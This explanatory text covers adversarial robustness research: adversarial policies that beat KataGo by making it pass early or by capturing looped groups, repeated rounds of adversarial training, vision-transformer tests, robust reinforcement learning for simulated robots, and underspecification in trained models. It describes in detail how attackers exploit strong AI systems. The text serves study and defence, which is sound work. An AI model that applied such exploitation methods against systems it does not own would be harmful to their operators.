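In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

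*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Given a board position, KataGo's neural network produces a policy (a probability for each possible next move) and a value (an estimate of the chance of winning). With the network alone, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. It becomes superhuman when it also searches ahead.

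The search examines positions one at a time, and each one counts as a visit. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after move c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, N and n(c) are the visits so far to the current position and to c, and α is a constant. The formula favours moves that look good and moves that the search has neglected. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same idea in reverse and assumes that the opponent will choose what is worst for KataGo. It then usually plays the move with the most visits.

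This search works poorly for exploiting an opponent with known faults because it predicts the opponent's moves from the player's own evaluation of positions. Wang and colleagues changed it so that, on the victim's turns, it draws a move from KataGo's policy. The adversary can then plan around moves that KataGo will make, including blunders. This version models KataGo without search, so it underestimates the strength of a victim that does search. A more faithful version runs KataGo's full search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search.

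The adversary learned through victim-play, which replaces self-play with games against a fixed victim. It trained only on positions from its own turns, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest victim.

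A random player loses every game to KataGo, so it learns little from the results. The researchers therefore used a curriculum, starting with an early saved version of KataGo and moving to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest version with its search turned off, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move, requiring a 75% win rate before each increase.

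An adversary could beat KataGo by becoming the better Go player. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues compared the computing power used to train the two programs and tested whether ordinary players could beat the adversary.

### Winning because KataGo passes

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. The scoring rules gave KataGo no points for areas that still had enemy stones in them, so the adversary won.

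KataGo had been trained on these computer rules and was configured to use them, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play. The losses were therefore more than a dispute about rules, although human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before scoring. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last stone, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its average lead at 134.5 points, when it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

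The attack that made KataGo pass too early was easy to stop. It failed when KataGo used 32 visits per move, and researchers also blocked it completely by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves. They then trained a new adversary against the modified program, and this one could win even when KataGo searched extensively.

### Winning by capturing a loop

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop, then surrounds and captures it. *Game analysis*, a set of annotated games from the same project, describes one game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9, after the adversary opened poorly. From move 20 the adversary built a small square of stones that seemed beyond rescue, and KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. The adversary began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have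 saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning can swing wildly near the end of such a game. In another game, the estimate was over 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move.

Wang and colleagues tested this "cyclic adversary" against KataGo and two other strong programs. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

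| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, with the passing rule | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, with the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, unmodified | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, unmodified | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo, unmodified | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

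The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, though even 58% would be remarkable against such a strong player.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but fewer than 2% as many games. Its games took more computation on average because the victim searched heavily in many of them. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation already won 94% of games against the modified program at 4,096 visits.

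More search does help KataGo. In ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. However, the search relies on the network's evaluation of each position it reaches, so it may not detect that a looped group is in danger until it gets close to the capture. The adversary seems to have learned to set longer traps by training against victims with stronger search. In samples of 25 games, the distance from KataGo's last chance to the capture averaged 6.4 moves for an earlier adversary against a victim with few visits, and 8.4 moves for the final adversary against a victim with ten million. When KataGo was given a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

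### Who can beat whom

The cyclic adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and so did many members of the public when the team put it on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games there, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at a slight disadvantage against humans because it planned its moves as if they were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

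Elo ratings, which many games use to rank players, cannot represent this result. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) of games. For a gap of 2,000 points, that is about one game in 100,000. The gap between a beginner and KataGo at 4,096 visits is larger, yet the adversary won 97.3% of the time. "Superhuman" here describes results against people who play normally.

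People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program, which another person ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He couldn't query the network during play or memorise an exact sequence of moves, so his success shows that the weakness is a general pattern that a person can recognise and use.

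The adversary itself did poorly by comparison against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, winning 3.5% of games against one and 6.1% against the other. Those rates are still notable for such a weak player, because the best humans almost never beat these programs. The adversary had never trained against them and planned its moves as if they were KataGo, so they often made moves it hadn't predicted. David Wu, who created KataGo, checked test positions by hand and found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged looped groups. The adversary therefore probably won so few games because it had difficulty steering unfamiliar opponents into a loop.

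Timbers and colleagues had independently used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. They also kept the victim fixed and used its policy to predict its moves during the search. They first checked the method on games small enough to calculate the best response exactly. Against random play, the method usually achieved at least 95% of what the best response could.

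Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of games against the AlphaZero replica without search and 65% when the replica had 800 visits per move. The replica's strength is hard to judge because it is private and has never played KataGo or a person. Indirect comparisons place it somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best. The KataGo result is stronger evidence that superhuman programs are vulnerable, since KataGo was clearly superhuman and other people have reproduced the attack, but the AlphaZero result makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to how KataGo was built.

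### Why a loop might confuse the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network. Each layer mainly combines information from a point on the board and its immediate neighbours, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. Wu suggests that the network learned to judge a group's safety by passing counts of liberties from stone to stone, which would work for a group shaped like a line or a tree but not for one that forms a large loop.

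Suppose five stones in a row have 2, 0, 1, 0 and 2 liberties, none of them shared, so the group has five in total. At each step, every stone adds its own liberties to the count it received from the left and passes the sum to the right. It does the same in the other direction. The middle stone eventually receives 2 from each side and adds its own 1 to get the correct total of 5. The second stone receives 2 from the left and 3 from the right, has none of its own, and also gets 5. The counts stop changing because the row has ends. In a branching group, each stone passes to each neighbour the sum of what it received from all its other neighbours plus its own liberties, and the total is still correct.

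Now suppose that 20 stones form a ring, such as the outline of a six-by-six square, and again have five liberties in total. A ring has no ends, so the counts keep going round. The clockwise count arriving at each stone reaches 5 after one full circuit of 20 steps and 10 after two. The anticlockwise count also reaches 10, so their sum at each stone is at least 20. A group that the opponent could soon capture would look very safe.

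A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network. Wu estimates that large loops probably matter in less than 0.1% of ordinary games, excluding groups that are safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A simple method that fails on large loops would therefore rarely be wrong in ordinary games. Small rings around a single point are extremely common, and a few layers can recognise them directly.

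The best evidence comes from Wu's comparison of two similar kinds of edited positions. In the first, a closed loop of stones surrounds an enemy group. In the second, the surrounding stones do not form a closed loop, but they can still trap the group because stones that touch only diagonally can block its escape without forming a single group. KataGo consistently misjudged the positions with a closed loop and had no trouble with the others. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the loop.

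Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In a position from a real game, they broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or the fate of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was mostly in a few of the 256 channels of one late layer. The same channels changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on looped positions.

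These experiments show that the loop causes the misjudgement, but they don't show that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes. KataGo already receives some liberty counts from a hand-written algorithm, so the fault may lie in a later judgement about whether the group can survive. Wu was more than 70% confident that the design of convolutional networks and the scarcity of loops together cause the problem, even if some details of the explanation are wrong.

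### Is this a failure of the data?

KataGo produced its own training data, about 57 million games for the version that lost. The rules determine who won each game, so no result was mislabeled or affected by anyone's prejudice. If loops are as rare in ordinary play as Wu believes, training on a representative sample of ordinary games would leave the same weakness. By the working test, biased data did not cause the failure.

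This failure resembles a coverage gap, but the number of relevant examples may not have been tiny. If 0.1% of the training games had contained a large loop, KataGo would have seen about 57,000 of them. The real number is unknown and may be much lower. Training minimises average loss, so even thousands of examples may have little effect when they make up such a small share and require a more complicated method. When KataGo's developers later started a small fraction of its training games from looped positions, its judgement of them began to improve, which supports this explanation.

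Self-play may also have helped preserve the error. The same network chooses moves for both sides, so if it rates a looped group as safe, the owner has no reason to defend it and the opponent has no reason to attack it. A mistake that neither side exploits seldom changes the result of a game, so training does little to correct it. Victim-play avoids this problem by training the attacker as a separate network, which gains reward by exploiting the victim's mistakes.

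An opponent can also change which positions are representative by steering the game toward them. Loops are rare in ordinary games, but the cyclic adversary produced a loop or near-loop even in all ten of its losses that Wang and colleagues examined, so a sample of its games would contain many of them. The opponent creates this distribution shift in response to the weakness, so a dataset drawn from past opponents' games can't be guaranteed to represent the next opponent's.

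Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from self-play and how much from the type of network. The adversary's much smaller convolutional network learned to create and capture loops, which suggests that a convolutional network can learn at least something about them. A participant in the online discussion where Wu set out his theory suggested that both causes could operate together. If the network can't recognise loops in general, training might teach it to avoid them in one corner of the board, and an adversary could then move the attack to another. Wu did not know whether a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, would do better, and other researchers have since tested one.

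## Can these weaknesses be trained away?

The most direct defence is adversarial training. It looks for parameters that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every example:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and δ is again the attacker's change, with ε as the limit on its size. Training alternates between the two problems:

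1. Hold the parameters fixed and search for the change δ that raises the loss most.
2. Hold that change fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on x + δ.
3. Search for new attacks, because the old ones may no longer be the worst for the new parameters.

If the search takes ten gradient steps per attack, the computer has to work through the network ten extra times before each update, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. The search also finds only an approximate maximum. A low loss at the end of training shows that the model withstands the attacks the search found, but a better search may find attacks that succeed. The training also covers only the kind and size of change that the developer chose.

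Adversarial training also seems to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The adversarially trained network of Schmidt and colleagues correctly classified about 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary network of Ilyas and colleagues.

### Must robustness lower ordinary accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the conflict can be part of the task. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, with one bold pattern and one faint but reliable pattern, a rule that uses both patterns is right almost 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift each pattern by 0.2 cuts that to about 8%, because the shift is twice the faint pattern's average size. A rule that uses only the bold pattern is right 84% of the time without an attack and 79% under attack, and no other weighted sum of the two patterns does better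 under attack. Choosing this more robust rule lowers accuracy without an attack by 15 percentage points, even with unlimited perfect data.

Accuracy and robustness need not conflict in other tasks. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most ε. If inputs from different classes always differ by more than 2ε, no altered input can be within ε of both classes, so some rule is right every time, with or without an attack. People can still recognise most attacked photographs, which suggests that accurate and robust rules exist for many pictures. In such cases the lost accuracy must come from having too few examples, a model that cannot represent the rule, or training that fails to find it. Both positions can be right, because whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the task and on how much the attacker may change.

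Go does not have this conflict, because perfect play does at least as well against a strange opponent as against a normal one. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go partly for that reason. Go programs are also far stronger than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the defenders knew which weakness to fix. To stop the attack that captures a loop of stones, a novice can learn to capture the small group inside the loop first.

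### Practising on hand-built positions

KataGo's developers had already begun using the first defence that Tseng and colleagues tested. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the loop attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. The program trained this way stopped losing to the original adversary.

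Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computation used for the defence, and it still won by capturing loops. Such adversaries win less often when KataGo searches further. The December 2023 version of KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move, but one retuned adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

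In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the same adversary won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary further against the May version, and it learned to build a larger, oblong loop. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by a V100 graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 to train KataGo.

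Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, reproduced both new attacks by hand against the December 2023 version. The original attack took him more than 20 attempts against KataGo at 512 visits. The larger loop worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If one round of training blocks one attack, many rounds might block them all. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, repeating the cycle nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play normally.

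In every round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. In total, training this adversary took 26% as much computation as training KataGo.

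All nine adversaries attacked loops. They varied the size and position of the loop and the shape of the group inside it. These variations make little difference to a human defender, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately.

An outside attacker would not normally have every intermediate version of the program. Tseng and colleagues therefore took an early adversary that had not yet learned to use loops and trained it against only the final program. It learned its own form of the loop attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% as much computation as the program. At 4,096 visits, it won 4%. Another new adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range.

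The defence therefore helped against new attackers when the program searched deeply, but it is hard to say how much, because progress in training an adversary is unpredictable. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The final program was also slightly worse at normal Go, losing 66% of its games to an unmodified KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. Perfect play would involve no such sacrifice, so this loss of strength came from the training method and not from the game.

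### Changing the type of network

Wu had suggested that convolutional networks misjudge loops because they pass information between neighbouring points. To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which doesn't have this limitation. The program learned only from games against itself.

*Vision transformer*, a set of annotated games from the project, describes three games the program played against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang, then lost to Ryan Li after making mistakes in a complicated corner opening. It won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that opening. KataGo once had the same weakness, which its developers fixed with hand-built positions.

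The original loop adversary had never played this program before, yet it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the program plays about as well as the best humans. Pelrine also beat the program with a loop.

The researchers built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the loop, its estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The program could also correct its original mistake by searching further, and at 2,048 visits its estimate for White was 6.5%.

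This rules out convolution as the only cause, although it may still contribute. A small convolutional network trained in a similar way became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer. The transformer had only 16 layers, and a much deeper one might do better. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because an agent that plays only against copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, so this explanation is untested.

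### The gift attack

One adversary found a weakness that did not involve loops. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids that move, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives.

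KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. Giving up the two stones would have gained it nothing even without the rule. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network generalised too far. Similar shapes appear fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves usually makes them harmless, and the choice of superko rule almost never matters. The training games could therefore be accurate and representative but still contain too few of the exceptions.

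KataGo needs to look only two or three moves ahead to detect the danger, so extra search helps much more than it does with loops. The adversary's win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack when KataGo used one visit but failed at 256 and 512. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 version at 512 visits.

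### Blocking known attacks and finding new ones

The Go experiments show that training can block a fixed attack with relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. But a defender has to withstand every attack, and Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack against every defence they tried.

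| Defended program | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retuned loop attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained loop attack | 4,096 | 4% |
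| Vision transformer | Retuned loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

New attacks generally take more computing power to find from scratch, but attackers can build on earlier ones. Counting all earlier training, the adversary that built larger loops took 3,671 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original. Someone who already had the older adversary needed only the last 293 GPU-days of training.

Wu thinks each adversary finds one or two of a very large number of flaws and then gains little from finding more. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview published in March 2026, he reported that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the general problem unsolved. Loops can differ in size, liberties and how they interact with surrounding groups, and there are too many combinations to cover by adding examples.

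Wu described another shortcut that fails on loops. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes cannot be captured. Players often call a one-point eye false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A group that forms a loop can survive with two eyes that are false by this rule. People make the same mistake at first, but they can usually learn the exception from a few examples.

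Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating a program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. None of these has yet produced a superhuman Go program that withstands new attacks in their tests.

### Robots that receive false readings

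Outside board games, most work on robust reinforcement learning concerns attackers who slightly alter what an agent observes, as in the earlier attacks on Atari players. The aim is to find a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that does well against the worst allowed adversary ν:

maximise over π the minimum over ν of V(π, ν)

V is the average reward when the agent follows π and ν alters its observations.

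Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) examined whether this must reduce ordinary performance in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. Earlier theory by some of the same researchers had shown that it need not if the allowed alterations never change which action is best, because the best policy without an attack can then also be the best under attack. In practice, training did not find such policies. The table gives average rewards for four simulated robots, along with the lowest result from six kinds of attack.

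| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training helped every robot under the worst attack but cut its ordinary reward by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the way training searches for a policy. Training improves a policy in small steps and can stop when no small step helps. Training against the strongest adversary creates many more of these stopping points, often at policies that are hard to disturb but earn little reward. Their method adjusts the adversary's strength during training to avoid stopping at these policies, and they report that it consistently beats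 plain adversarial training.

A newer method tries to avoid the cost of training an adversary. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, introduced Advis, which reuses the runs that an agent has already completed in ordinary training. It first calculates how far an allowed change to each observation could move the network's output. From this it estimates how likely the agent would have been to take each recorded action under the worst alteration. It then gives each run a weight:

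weight = product over all steps of (worst-case probability of the action taken ÷ its original probability)

Suppose a run has three actions, each with an original probability of 0.5 and a worst-case probability of 0.25. Each action contributes a factor of 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5, so the run's weight is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and its reward counts for one-eighth as much. Averaging the weighted rewards estimates how the agent would do under attack, without any new runs. The agent is then trained to raise this estimate or to reduce the gap between it and the ordinary reward.

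The weights can become unstable over long runs. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. Advis therefore works with short sections of each run, and it raises the attacker's limit gradually as the agent becomes more robust.

Andam and colleagues compared Advis with five other defences on three simulated robots. It had the highest worst-case reward on all three.

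| Robot | Advis, no attack | Advis, worst attack | Best worst-case reward among the other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 | 4,111 | 4,028 |
| Hopper | 2,600 | 1,569 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 | 2,155 | 1,624 |

Advis's lead on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper, Advis had the lowest reward of the six methods without an attack, and the worst attack still removed about 40% of it. On Walker2d, the worst attack removed more than half. Advis improves on the other defences, but attacks still greatly reduce its agents' reward.

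How Andam and colleagues tested the defences may matter as much as the method. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The attacker settings that worked best against one defence were often ineffective against another, so an agent can look robust because nobody tried the right settings. Average results can also mislead. When they ranked five agents by mean or median reward across 432 attackers, the top agent failed catastrophically against some attackers.

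## Why do models with the same test score give different answers?

Suppose every cow in a set of training pictures stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. Let x₁ describe the animal's shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and x₂ the background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand). A linear model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Because x₁ equals x₂ in every picture, all pairs of weights that add up to 1 give the same total. Testing on held-out pictures from the same source can't distinguish these models either.

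The pair of weights a model ends up with depends on its random starting weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature, and the features are always equal in training, so both weights move by the same amount at every step. The difference between them stays at its starting value. If the target scores are +1 and −1, a run that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.3 ends with 0.8 and 0.2. A run that starts with −0.4 and 0.4 ends with 0.1 and 0.9. A cow on sand scores 0.6 with the first model and −0.8 with the second, so they give opposite answers.

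A training process is underspecified when it can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use. Statisticians have long known that equally accurate models can give different answers for the same input. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues examined how much this matters in systems built for practical use.

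### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained each kind of model repeatedly while varying a choice that should not matter. Usually this was the random seed, a number that determines a computer's "random" choices, such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the models scored about the same on an ordinary test set, then tested them on altered or unfamiliar cases.

For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a large pretrained network, 30 times, varying the seed and the method of setting the new starting weights.

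| Test pictures | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

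The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures gave little indication of its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease performed similarly on pictures from the types of camera used in training. On pictures from a new type, they varied more in how reliably they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. There were only 287 pictures from the new type, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but sampling noise alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.007). The evidence from ten models for skin conditions is weaker. The researchers checked whether accuracy varied unusually within each of four skin types and found one p-value of 0.03. Across four independent checks, chance would produce at least one value that low about 11% of the time.

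The clinical-record test used a model that predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three designs of the network's repeating unit. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis. For records from midnight to 6 a.m., the gap between the best and worst versions grew modestly, from 1.2 to 2.0 points on the study's accuracy measure. Individual decisions were much less stable. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon and removed the extra tests, 1,794 decisions changed in one version and 1,970 changed in another that differed only in its seed, but only 526 of these changes were the same in both.

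In the genomics test, each model predicted pressure inside the eye from 129 genetic variants and a few facts such as age. Variants often occur together, so the researchers grouped them into 129 clusters and built 1,000 linear models, each using one variant from every cluster. The models were trained on data from British people and performed similarly on that group, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

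### Is this just a mismatch between training and use?

Most of these failures appeared when conditions changed, so they could look like ordinary distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the best-scoring model for the training data must rely on something misleading. For example, a network learned to use the ink marks that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they thought cancerous. The marks reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would lower the test score. Identically trained models should all share a structural defect, but if the cause is underspecification, they should differ, and some may already behave well.

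Underspecification can occur even when the data are accurate and the formula is the right kind, as an epidemic model shows. Suppose each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. That rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.35 and D = 20, so the two versions fit the early case counts equally well. But if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the standard equations give a peak of about 23% of the population infected at once in the first version and 58% in the second.

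The two kinds of failure also call for different remedies. If a system is underspecified, a developer should be able to remove a dubious signal without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time of day, and it scored 0.368, slightly above the earlier range of 0.346 to 0.366. But deleting a feature doesn't guarantee that a model will stop using the information it carried. They could still recover the time of day from the new model's internal activity with 85% accuracy, so other entries in the records had carried the same information.

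The photograph results support a limited version of the claim. Pixelation cut ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points, so nearly all of the loss was common to every copy. Underspecification explains the differences between copies but not this shared loss. Varying only the seed produces few of the possible models, so the true range of accuracy may be wider.

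Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. When he split the test pictures into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their apparent advantage was almost entirely luck. Seeds did produce real differences in overall quality when the test pictures came from a different source than the training pictures.

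Underspecification is therefore distinct from distribution shift. Models with the same test score can disagree about individual cases without a shift, though their average performance often differs only after one. Only 36.2% of Jordan's networks correctly classified one particular test picture. In D'Amour's study, pairs of ResNet-50 copies with almost the same accuracy disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

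### Shortcuts and simple features

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a pattern, such as the grass behind the cows, that predicts the answer in the training and test data but is not part of the intended solution. According to D'Amour and colleagues, Robert Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that many models can do well on an ordinary test set, but only some solve the problem as intended. Geirhos's team also noted that seemingly arbitrary choices, including the training procedure, can make some solutions easier to reach than others.

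A small change to the cow example shows how training can make a model rely more on one pattern than another. If the background signal is twice as strong as the shape signal and both weights start at zero, each step changes the background weight twice as much as the shape weight. Training ends with a weight of 0.2 on shape and 0.4 on background, so the background supplies 0.8 of a typical cow's score of 1. A cow on sand scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model labels it a camel. Starting the weights close to zero gives nearly the same result, whatever the seed.

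Simplicity bias can make identically trained models agree on a wrong answer. The infrared tumour detectors that made almost no use of the tissue's shapes are probably a real example. Comparing models trained with different random seeds would not reveal such a shared shortcut, because it shows only behaviour that training leaves to chance.

How much a model relies on some shortcuts varies with the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between the difference in similarity and the share of women in each occupation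 ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. More accurate models were only slightly more likely to show this pattern, so good performance did not depend on strong gender associations.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly can disagree on as few as none of the questions or as many as 60%. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured such disagreement on medical images in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. For each of 20 combinations of a dataset and a network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The blood-cell models had 11,959 training images and were about 99% accurate, while the ultrasound models had 546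 and were about 88% accurate.

These figures need care, because a case counts as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest. The models' performance may also be less equal than the title suggests. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so the main statistical test could not distinguish models whose accuracies differed by as much as 16 points. A second test, which compared models image by image, found more differences. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best one.

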